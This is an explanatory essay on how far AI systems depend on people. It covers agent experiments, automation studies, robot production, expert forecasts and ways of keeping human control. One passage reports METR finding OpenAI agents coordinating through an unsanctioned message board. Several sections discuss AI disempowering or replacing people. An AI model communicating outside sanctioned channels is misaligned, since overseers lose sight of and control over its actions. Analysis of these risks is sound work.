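The largest group in these experiments had 200 agents, and they only had to pick letters. The pricing agents in Lee's study ran for at most a few hundred rounds, and most team tasks ended when the agents finished one piece of work. The experiments are small and short partly because they are expensive to run. Running 74 of Paliskara's scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents takes about 3.4 billion tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), nine agents from three companies played Pokémon side by side and shared a chat channel, but five reached their spending limits before the planned 36 hours ended. Loyalties or dependence that took months to develop would not appear in runs this short.

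The experimenters also chose the goals. Agents told to maximise profit raised prices, and agents told to finish a game helped one another finish it. Such experiments measure how well agents coordinate on goals people give them, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would develop a common goal of their own.

Most groups also consisted of copies of one model, and all of Srinivasan's teams used Claude. Copies may predict one another better than different models would, which could make AI systems look more cohesive than they are in a market with many models. Copies may also share blind spots, which could make teams look less capable than a group of different models would be. A closer test of the scenario would give agents from rival companies their own resources, let the agents decide whether to pool those resources, and run for months.

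## How deployed AI systems combine, and how far they depend on people

Outside controlled experiments, AI agents already work and talk together in much larger groups than any of these experiments used. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents on a single problem, and about 185,000 agents have posted on a social network built for them.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes problem is to determine whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit, even when the motion starts smoothly. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains how the company's staff organised the agents that solved it. On 1 September they assigned some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth, and others to prove that it can break down. Agents could message others in their own group.

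Staff also set easier problems, and nearly 100 agents solved one, about fluids without viscosity, in around 50 hours. This persuaded them that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target. Staff moved agents over from other problems, showed them the new solution, and switched to a better-trained version of the model when it became available. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The agents produced the proof 88 hours after the launch. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to put it into a form that a computer could check.

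The agents sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens while working on Navier–Stokes. They produced roughly 48,000 tokens, the length of a short book, for every message they sent, so they did most of their thinking separately.

OpenAI's staff chose the goal, reassigned the agents and decided which ideas should spread, so the group did not organise itself as an ant colony does. The company also paid for the work, and executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

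### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a discussion site that opened in January 2026, is a better guide to what agents do without a common task. It works like Reddit, except that AI agents write the posts and comments and do the voting. People set up the agents and give them instructions, then mostly let them act on their own. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) analysed 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from the site's first eight months.

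Activity on Moltbook peaked during the launch, when about 124,000 agents were active in a week, and then fell by more than a factor of ten. Even in discussions with at least 25 comments, the longest chain of replies was typically only three comments long, and larger discussions had more parallel replies but not longer chains. On Reddit, a discussion with twice as many comments gets about twice as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it got only about 73% more.

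In other respects the agents resembled people online. Interest in a post faded at about the same rate as on Twitter, and a few posts received most of the attention. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an earlier finding that the top 10% of posts got 96.64% of all upvotes.

The best evidence of cohesion comes from *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which followed 148,000 agents through the first month. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted each community's norms and enforced them on others. But people on Reddit also enforce norms without sharing any larger goal. Language models were trained on a great deal of what those people wrote, so the agents may partly have been imitating them.

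The number of independent participants is also unclear. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but only about 12% ever posted or commented. According to De Marzo and colleagues, the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled all these accounts, an average of 88 each, and that the site could not check whether an account was acting by itself. Agents with the same owner might agree only because they had the same instructions. The decline is equally hard to interpret, because an agent stops posting when its owner loses interest and switches it off.

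AI agents sometimes cooperate without permission. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found OpenAI agents coordinating through an unsanctioned message board. But agents still depend on computers that people build, power and repair.

### Doing tasks and replacing workers

Even if an AI can do a task, the firm using it may still need as many employees. A firm can cut most of its staff while its suppliers need as many workers as before. AI would be self-sufficient only if the whole chain of production, from the mine to the data centre, ran without people. Most figures on automation cover individual tasks or firms rather than the whole chain.

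The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to Epoch AI. Together the projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and were worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 each. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

When the index came out, the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that, less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% on a budget of $150 a project. Newer models may well do better. Some failures were hard to spot. Asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model the picture supposedly showed was a malformed block.

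The Center also tried an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with people about earlier models. The AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. This supports the argument that people will need to keep checking AI's work for some time, at least where checking a design means opening it in specialist software and examining it closely.

When clients can use AI themselves, workers can lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes research by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers on the website Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings also became about 7.8% less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rate became more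 useful. Clients still needed people for most of this work, but they seem to have cared less about whom they hired.

Some demand has moved elsewhere. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. OpenAI has an interest in that finding, though it doesn't conflict with Siddiq and Zhang's. Drivers may have fewer alternatives. In The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026), Uber warns that robotaxis could mean less work for many of them in the long run. A taxi company with no drivers would still need people to build and repair its cars.

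Adoption figures are an even worse guide to how far AI depends on people, because a firm counts as an adopter whether it uses AI to replace its staff or to help them. Binder (2026) reports in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did, but all three technologies spread through workplaces full of people.

### What AI needs to keep running

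Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, proposes a strict test of self-sufficiency in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep copying itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. At first it could fit more copies onto existing computers by making its software more efficient. Eventually it would have to produce new computers, while continuing to repair the old ones and everything that powers them.

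AI is nowhere near passing this test. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, debate what stands in the way. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people, but says somebody should map the whole chain and count them. Lee expects people to remain necessary for much longer than Cotra does.

AI systems need electricity, and people run the power stations and maintain the grid. AI Impacts concluded from this that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. The dependence is growing. The IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025) reports that the largest data centre projects are moving from tens of megawatts to gigawatts, with one planned campus needing five gigawatts.

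Lee assumes that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories, while people keep the machines working. Much of what these people know is not in any manual, such as which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Lee suspects that if everyone in the industry vanished, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra answers that AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the main manufacturer, can supply, so it is profitable to train AI on the workers' knowledge. Cotra adds that a sufficiently capable AI could rediscover the rest by trial and error. Neither claims to know the industry well enough to settle this.

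**Mining.** By 2030 data centres could use more than half a million tonnes of copper and 75,000 tonnes of silicon a year, according to the IMF. China does 80–90% of the world's refining of several critical materials, so an AI system cut off from China could run short of them. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile has one job a robot can't do, a person has to be there to do it. Binder is less concerned, because mining is only about 1% of economic output and even a large rise in its costs would barely slow growth. But an economy still can't do without mining. Mitochondria survived in the parasite *Giardia* because they did a similarly minor job that nothing else could do.

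**Construction.** Building crews put up data centres using machines that mostly have human operators. Binder's picture of an automated economy includes self-driving cranes and excavators, but he expects the rush to build that economy to raise demand for construction workers at first. Factories might also hire more people during the boom.

Repair may be the hardest link to automate because the work is so varied and scattered. Lee gives the examples of climbing a telephone pole to replace a cable and moving through a crawl space to connect one. A robot might do 99% of such a job and still need a person on the spot for the rest. He has also followed a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. They seemed to work well six years ago but still aren't everywhere, and he suspects the cost of keeping them running is part of the reason.

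AI has taken over more of the work in research than anywhere else in the chain. Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) adds that AI increasingly writes the tests and checks the code too. It cites METR's estimates of the longest tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. That length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. The trend can't simply be extended to other kinds of work, since AI did no worse on the Remote Labor Index's long projects than on its short ones.

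People still choose the problems and redirect the work, as they did for Navier–Stokes. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra guesses that if AI agents had to do all AI research alone, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not sure, and would not be very surprised if they could already make slow progress.

AI earns a lot for the companies that sell it, but people decide how to spend the money. AI has been less successful at running businesses itself. In January 2026 Cotra noted that Claude Opus 4.5 could not manage a profitable vending machine, and in August Binder compared watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

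AI systems depend on legal permission, and governments can restrict them at short notice. Binder mentions that the United States temporarily imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of its hacking abilities. He thinks regulation would slow automation but not stop it, since any country that allowed robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

Unlike the rest of the chain, money and permission are things AI needs only while people are in charge. In a world without people, nobody would have to pay for electricity or apply for a building permit, but power stations and chip factories would still need workers of some kind. The need for money and permission gives people a way to refuse, but only while someone can enforce the refusal.

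### People as hands

AI could take over the planning of physical work long before robots could do the work itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts a stage in which people wear cameras and microphones while AI tells them what to do. It estimates that this could double individual workers' output, triple organisations' output through better management, and double the number of manual workers as office jobs disappeared. Together, these changes would multiply physical output roughly tenfold.

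Employment could therefore stay high at this stage while people lost control over what they did. Lee thinks such a society would be possible at least a decade before robots could replace everyone cheaply, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it. They would still have leverage because they could refuse to work, like the hands that refused to feed the stomach in Menenius Agrippa's story.

### The state of robots

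*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how quickly output has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for output to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
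| Drones | 16 million | 2.8 years |

Humanoids are the fastest-growing type of robot, but from a tiny base. They can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. The robots that do useful work in large numbers are specialised, such as arms bolted to a factory floor.

Cotra and Binder think humanoids mainly lack good enough minds. If so, progress in AI could make existing bodies useful quite suddenly. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees have farmed and welded with simple metal hooks, so a crude body under skilled control can do a great deal. This argument is strong on dexterity but weaker on durability, which Lee considers just as important. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days.

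Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked day and night. It would save about $5,000 a week in labor costs. If it broke down every week, as in one of Lee's examples, and each repair cost more than $5,000, it would never pay for itself.

Lee expects firms to keep pairing cheap, specialised robots with people who carry parts to them, unload them and fix them. Each person would oversee far more production than today, and the number of workers might fall by 95% or more without reaching zero.

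### How fast robots could build more robots

If robots could do every job in the chain, they could also build more robots, and their numbers would grow without more people. Several studies have estimated how long each doubling would take.

| What doubles | Time to double |
|---|---|
| The world's robots, in their most recent doubling (Forethought) | 6 years |
| Robots that build robots, with present hardware (Forethought) | About 1 year |
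| Output of a fully automated economy (Binder) | About 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays |
| The fastest robots that physics might allow (Forethought) | Days or weeks |

Forethought reached its one-year figure in two ways. First, American factories and their equipment are worth about twice what manufacturing adds to the economy in a year, so they would double in about two years if manufacturing did nothing except reproduce them. Better management by AI might make this two to four times faster. The second method starts with a manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock with the skill of the best workers might do six times as much, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar figure, less than six months. Forethought lengthened its five months to one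 or two years because such rapid growth would also require new factories, then shortened that to about a year because AI would make planning and design cheaper.

Binder worked from US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He calculated how fast the economy could grow if robots replaced all workers and industry reinvested everything it made. If it reinvested only half, output would still double every 20 months. His result and Forethought's are not fully independent, because Forethought credits him with suggesting the first of its methods.

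The figure of days or weeks is much more speculative. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so animals with brains can reproduce that fast. But that doesn't mean anyone could build a machine that copies itself as quickly and can also make chips and power stations.

All of these estimates assume that AI can already run robots as well as people run their bodies, so they don't show how near self-sufficiency is. Growth would also be slower at first. Binder expects the first doubling of total output to take several years, and that of electricity generation about four. Denain and Rivière, who leave out robots building robots, identify a shortage of reducers, the precision gears that humanoids need in their joints. Current production of reducers would supply only about 500,000 robots a year. A shortage like this might not show up in Binder's tables, which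 average over whole industries.

Denain and Rivière think that if demand surged at the end of 2027, the world could be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and perhaps 5 to 10 million if gear production expanded quickly. Even at 3 million a year, making 30 million robots, roughly enough to replace the people in Cotra's guess one for one, would take a decade. That assumes none wore out in the meantime.

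Rapid growth also doesn't require self-sufficiency. Binder points out that if people had to keep doing one task in every 20, workers from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow about twentyfold before workers ran short. Machines would then produce nearly all output, but production would still stop if people stopped working. Workers would also have to retrain and move to where the task was, and judging by Lee's mine in Chile, that would not always be easy.

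### How anyone could tell

In every major industry so far, removing all the people would cut output to zero. Tractors have made farming far more productive, but they would produce nothing without farmers. Cotra uses "adequacy" for the point at which an industry could first produce something without people. At "parity", removing the machines would reduce output more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only slows the computer down.

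People might not notice if AI reached adequacy, the point at which it could just about do the work without them. Nobody is going to remove everyone from an industry to test this, and a company has no reason to hand its research to AIs that can barely manage it. A factory that ran for months without staff would not show that AI had reached adequacy, because its spare parts, electricity and software would probably come from places that did have staff.

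A more convincing demonstration would be a group of mines, power stations, chip factories and robot workshops that ran with nobody on site or operating them remotely, and bought nothing made by people. It would have to run until every original machine had worn out and been replaced by one the group had made. That would show that the whole chain of production could run without people, though not necessarily that it could survive an earthquake or an exhausted mine.

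Earlier signs would be easier to see. Lee would change his mind if cheap, durable humanoids began to spread quickly through ordinary jobs, even if their hands were clumsy. Cotra wants to track the smallest number of people who could keep AI's supply chain running. That number would matter long before it reached zero, because tens of millions of workers in many countries would be hard for anyone to control, but if AI needed only a few thousand, it could rely on people who were coerced or willing to help.

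## What forecasters expect and which roles people want kept for humans

Nobody has worked out how few people AI would need to keep running, so forecasts of when it might need none depend largely on judgement. Researchers have surveyed experts many times, but mostly about when AI will outperform people or how likely it is to kill them. Very few have asked whether people might survive without having any role.

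### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The largest of these surveys, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), is now three years old. It covered 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. About 15% of those contacted took part.

Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047. Others answered a similar question about every occupation, and their combined forecast reached an even chance only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues don't know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the second group first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation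 seem harder.

The question's format also affected the forecasts. When asked to name the year when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks, researchers put it 17 years away. The answers of those asked to give the chance for particular years implied 34 years.

Grace and colleagues also asked about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using three wordings for different groups of respondents.

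| Cause named in the question | Median answer | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so the median in the last row should be no higher than the median in the first. It is twice as high, perhaps because a specific cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

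All three wordings also combine extinction with disempowerment. A respondent who was sure that machines would run the world and keep people in comfort could reasonably have answered 0% or 100%, depending on whether they counted that outcome as "severe". Wright's odds likewise depended on what he counted as doom.

Some of the survey's other forecasts have already failed. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a famous mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but it solved Navier–Stokes in three. They expected machines to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI solved such a problem, yet humanoid robots still can't do much useful work. So they misjudged the order as well as the speed. The order matters because AI would have to do physical work as well as intellectual work to be self-sufficient.

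### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which repeatedly questions the same AI experts. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that repeated questioning may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

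In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050. The definition of AGI was a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Such a system could still need people for physical work, such as mining the copper it depends on. The experts answered in April and May 2026, before AI solved Navier–Stokes, so their dates may have changed since.

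In this question, panellists predict what other panellists will agree on, which is easy to confuse with their own beliefs. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after an error over a similarly framed question.

A few weeks later, the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 in which more than 10% of the world's people die within a five-year period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put it at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

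The median expert therefore thought that even if machines could soon do everything as well as people, there was a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe this century. This counts against the idea that people will quickly be eliminated once machines surpass them. But it doesn't mean the experts expected people to keep a role, since billions could survive without work or influence.

The panel's question about democracy comes closer to measuring influence. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Drago and Laine's intelligence curse would predict something like this, though a country can turn authoritarian for many other reasons.

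The choice of experts can matter even more than the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an earlier project in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked on the question together. The group that was already concerned put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. An average across all participants would mostly reflect how many people the organisers had invited from each group.

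### What the public fears

Polls of the public usually measure concern rather than probability, and people can worry a great deal about something they think unlikely. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of Americans concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But when LEAP asked for the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050, the public's answer was 35%, compared with 62% for experts. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not end it.

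A few polls ask about life without a role. In May 2026, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked US adults to choose between two statements. About 64% agreed that AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36% that it would help them find greater purpose by freeing them from routine ones. A year earlier, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) surveyed about 1,000 adults on how AI would affect identity, meaning and purpose. In that poll, 42% expected more harm than good and 9% expected more good than harm, so about half chose neither. The newer question had no option for undecided people, which probably explains much of the rise on both sides.

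### Essays by experts

For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, Anderson and Rainie (2026) invited more than 4,000 experts to comment and heard from 386, who were not a random sample. More than half of them expected advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. "Influence" is a broad term that could include something as minor as a map app suggesting a route.

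The essays range from delight to alarm. Adam Thierer, a technology policy expert, thinks the coming change "will be our finest moment". Roger Spitz fears "superstupidity", in which people rely on systems they don't understand and may drop out of decisions altogether. Nigel Cameron predicts that governments will keep official employment high by repeatedly lowering the retirement age, and will tax machines to make up the lost revenue. Of these forecasts, Cameron's is the closest to a future in which people survive in comfort without being needed.

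John Smart, who heads the Acceleration Studies Foundation, forecasts a symbiosis between people and AI instead. Smart (2026) sees AI as the newest in a series of networks that began with chemistry and genes and continued through cells, brains and cultures. In his view, older networks don't disappear when a new one emerges but change how they relate to it. Each person would have a personal AI that knows their values and acts for them. Millions of these personal AIs would resist any large, centralised AI that tried to take too much power, and the large AIs would restrain any personal ones that turned malicious.

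Smart is right that genes, cells and brains all still exist, but a layer can survive while many of its members disappear. Bacteria are flourishing as a group, but the bacterium *Hodgkinia* has vanished from most of the Japanese cicadas that Matsuura and colleagues examined.

Smart's balance of power also depends on a forecast about computing. He cites Epoch AI's estimate that the computing power behind small, local AI is growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for big centralised systems, and he expects local AI to be the more capable of the two by 2031. At those rates, local computing would gain on centralised computing by a factor of four each year, or about 1,000 over five years. If local computing grew only tenfold a year, the five-year gain would be a factor of 32. Personal AIs would also still need chips from the same few factories as other AIs.

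He adds that no government has withstood a nonviolent movement that mobilised 3.5% of the population. He suggests that people could reach this threshold by having their AIs organise boycotts and legal challenges. But a system that didn't need customers could ignore even a well-organised boycott.

### Which jobs Americans would hand over

Surveys of experts usually exclude work where being human is itself an advantage. Grace and colleagues, for example, told respondents to ignore cases such as jury service. Simon Friis and James Riley studied this kind of work directly. Their 2025 paper drew on a survey of 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Respondents judged each occupation twice, first with AI as it was at the time and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and more cheaply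 than people.

The public supported automating 30% of occupations with AI as it was, and 58% with better AI. So for many jobs, people objected to the quality of AI's work rather than to automation itself.

However, respondents still opposed automating 12% of occupations because they found it morally repugnant. The post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists the highest and lowest scores on the paper's seven-point scale of repugnance.

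| Most repugnant to automate | Score | Least repugnant to automate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clergy | 5.91 | File clerks | 2.17 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges | 5.62 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Athletes | 5.52 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |

The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 for each occupation. That is enough to distinguish how people feel about clergy from how they feel about file clerks, but not to say whether they feel more strongly about clergy than about childcare workers. The 12% is a share of occupations rather than workers, so a job that employs a few thousand people has the same weight as one that employs a million.

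People outside the United States share some of these attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, cites Japanese respondents who opposed using AI to raise children or care for people.

People who do a job may also see it differently from the public. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations rated their own tasks and favoured automating 46.1% of them, even after considering the risk to their jobs. Many wanted to free up time for more valuable work, which is a reason to automate part of a job, provided that somebody will still pay for the rest.

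### Would demand for human company preserve work?

Opinion is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do, but better evidence about what people will want to buy. The essay *Will I still have a job* argues that when AI makes every product equally good, customers will care more about the human element. People already pay to watch Olympic races, even though a robot could in principle run faster.

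Sport and music could employ few people this way, because one singer can entertain millions. Personal care could employ more, since a carer can give full attention to only one person at a time. If everyone wanted one hour a week of paid, undivided attention, about 3% of the population could provide it by working 35 hours a week. Two hours a day for everyone would take 40% of the population, not far below the share who have jobs now. Demand for human company could preserve many jobs, but only if people wanted much more of that company than they buy today.

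What people say about human care may not match what they choose. Anyone can reject robot clergy without giving anything up, even someone who never goes to church, but a tired parent might accept a machine babysitter at a tenth of the price. Many people already turn to AI for company. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for emotional or social purposes. These users make up 27% of American adults online, and 31% of these users, or about 8% of online adults, consider their chatbot a friend. Some prefer chatbots to dealing with people, according to Imagining the Digital Future Center's *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026).

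If most other jobs disappeared, far more people would compete to be carers, which would push wages down. Customers would also need a source of income. Suppose people spend 12% of their income on human services and the rest on things made by machines. If people own the machines, the money spent on machine-made goods comes back to them as profit, and they can spend 12% of it on care again. If the machines own themselves and buy no care, $100 of income for carers leads to only $12 of spending on other carers, then $1.44, and soon almost nothing. People could still look after one another without pay, but this would give them no money for food.

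Even well-paid carers would have little leverage over the machines, since a strike would hurt only patients and parents. In an essay for the Elon collection, the philosopher Stephen Downes expects a class of "experiencers", rather like today's influencers, who would do new things so that AI could keep learning from them. Because AI would depend on this work, it would give people something to bargain with until AI could learn as much from its own robots and sensors.

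Judges differ from the other roles because their work involves power as well as care or company. Americans' reluctance to automate that work could lead to laws that keep people in charge of some decisions.

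## Whether people could live well without being needed

Laws that keep people in charge of some decisions help only while somebody can enforce them. If machines no longer needed people's work, people could not enforce such laws by refusing to work. People might still be safe, have a say in how the world is run and find their lives meaningful, but none of these guarantees the others. A pet can be safe but has no say, and a retired millionaire can be safe and have a vote but still find life pointless.

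### Dogs and squirrels

According to Shortform's *Is AI The Next Stage Of Human Evolution?* (2026), a summary of a podcast interview with Wright, the early AI researcher Ed Fredkin thought machines would first be oddly good at some things and bad at others. He expected later, superintelligent machines to be so powerful that they would take no more notice of people than people take of squirrels. Wright himself makes a comparison with dogs, which people could get rid of but don't, partly because they believe dogs have feelings.

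The squirrel comparison depends on machines and people rarely competing for the same things. Squirrels live in parks and gardens on food that people don't want, but builders clear woods for houses without considering the squirrels there. People also act against squirrels that cause trouble. British foresters trap and shoot grey squirrels because they strip the bark from young trees. People need far more land and energy than squirrels, and they could cause far more trouble, for example by building a rival AI.

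Labenz told Wright on The Cognitive Revolution that AI might be the ultimate invasive species. Nature centres around the world display much the same kinds of animals, such as frogs, snakes and bees, because their ancestors spread across the globe and displaced others. Humans also drove their own closest relatives and many large animals to extinction. Labenz thinks people unconsciously assume that something will protect them from a similar fate.

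Comparing people to pet dogs assumes that machines would care about people's feelings. The comparison offers limited comfort, because owners decide whether their dogs may breed, and shelters kill many unwanted dogs. Dogs were also useful for hunting and guarding, and people then bred them for thousands of years to be good company. A machine that wanted pets might change people in the same way.

Wright's hope that a conscious AI would sympathise with people rests partly on his experience with his dogs. He suspects he would have treated them less considerately if he had believed they felt nothing. But nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly. In *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), a podcast on AI and law, Wright joked that he was 99.99% sure his wife was conscious and 98% sure about his dog. So people would struggle to check whether an AI had the feelings they were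 relying on.

An AI could also value conscious minds without valuing people in particular. Suppose the energy that supports one person could run ten digital minds, each just as happy. An AI that wanted as much happiness as possible would replace the person. An AI that thought it wrong to get rid of anyone who already existed would not, just as most dog owners don't swap an old dog for two puppies.

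### A say without leverage

NPR's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015) asks whether the weak can persuade the strong that they matter, and suggests that more intelligent machines might also be more reasonable. Under the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence doesn't guarantee this. Such persuasion has sometimes worked among people. Parliament voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the British Empire, although enslaved people had no vote and many of the Britons who petitioned for abolition had nothing to gain from it. Moral argument was not the only cause, since a large revolt in Jamaica less than two years earlier had convinced some politicians that slavery could not last.

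Retired people have little economic leverage but a lot of political influence. In the 2020 US presidential election, about 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, and politicians are wary of cutting pensions. But these votes count because working-age officials, judges and soldiers accept the results. Most of them have ageing parents and expect to grow old themselves. A machine would have neither of these reasons to respect the votes of people who no longer work.

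Children can't vote or strike, yet most of them are safe because adults love them. They may still be worse off for having no vote. In 2021 the US government increased its payments to families, and child poverty fell to 5.2% on the Census Bureau's broader measure. Congress then let the increase lapse while pensions continued, and child poverty rose to 12.4% in 2022. The comparison is imperfect, because parents vote too and Congress had designed the increase to be temporary.

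Animals are a closer match for people under a self-sufficient AI, because they will never gain political power and the people who hold it will never be in their position. The main US animal welfare law doesn't cover animals that farmers raise for food. But the European Union banned the barest cages for laying hens from 2012, because enough voters and campaigners cared about the hens, even though the hens couldn't demand better treatment.

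People without leverage can keep their rights if those in power want them to. Retired people and children can count on family ties, and animals on sympathy. People living under a self-sufficient AI would have to count on whatever concern for them its developers had managed to build in. Their right to vote, like their safety, would then depend on whether alignment had succeeded.

### Ways to keep control

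People have more leverage now than they would once AI could run without them, so most proposals for keeping control would have to take effect before then. Wright's first wish is for more time. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up AI progress or slow it down, he answered "Slow, slow, slow." He could support a temporary pause in large training runs, and he points out that companies would still have plenty to do with their existing models. But he would want each country to be able to see that the others were complying, because fear of secret projects could otherwise lead people to demand a pre-emptive attack.

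The chips might make checking possible. Labenz described proposals for data centres to report whether they were training a new model or running an existing one, though the proposals still need serious technical work.

Wright also wants international rules that centralise only as much power as is needed to keep AI under control. He prefers the phrase "global governance" to "world government", and wants every country to keep a say. He worries that centralisation could lead to a global dictatorship, which would have no outside rival to restrain it. He sees a similar danger within countries, where a president could gain too much control over AI in the name of safety. Some problems might need only an agreement between the United States and China.

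Such agreements would require what Wright calls cognitive empathy, understanding how an opponent sees things without necessarily sympathising. People tend to blame an enemy's bad actions on its character, but they readily notice the political pressures that push their own leaders or allies into doing the same thing. Wright would like an AI tool that could research how people in any country see a dispute and what limits their government's choices. He also favours trade and scientific exchange, because countries that deal with each other every day learn more than inspectors can.

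The obvious objection is that rivalry will prevent all this. Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who interviewed Wright on *Scaling Laws*, pointed out that Cold War strategists would also have liked the superpowers to be friends, but they lacked a way to make cooperation safe for both sides. Labenz gave the case for racing, which is that a careful company with a lead of three to six months at the critical time, perhaps in 2028 or 2029, could spend that time making its AI safe.

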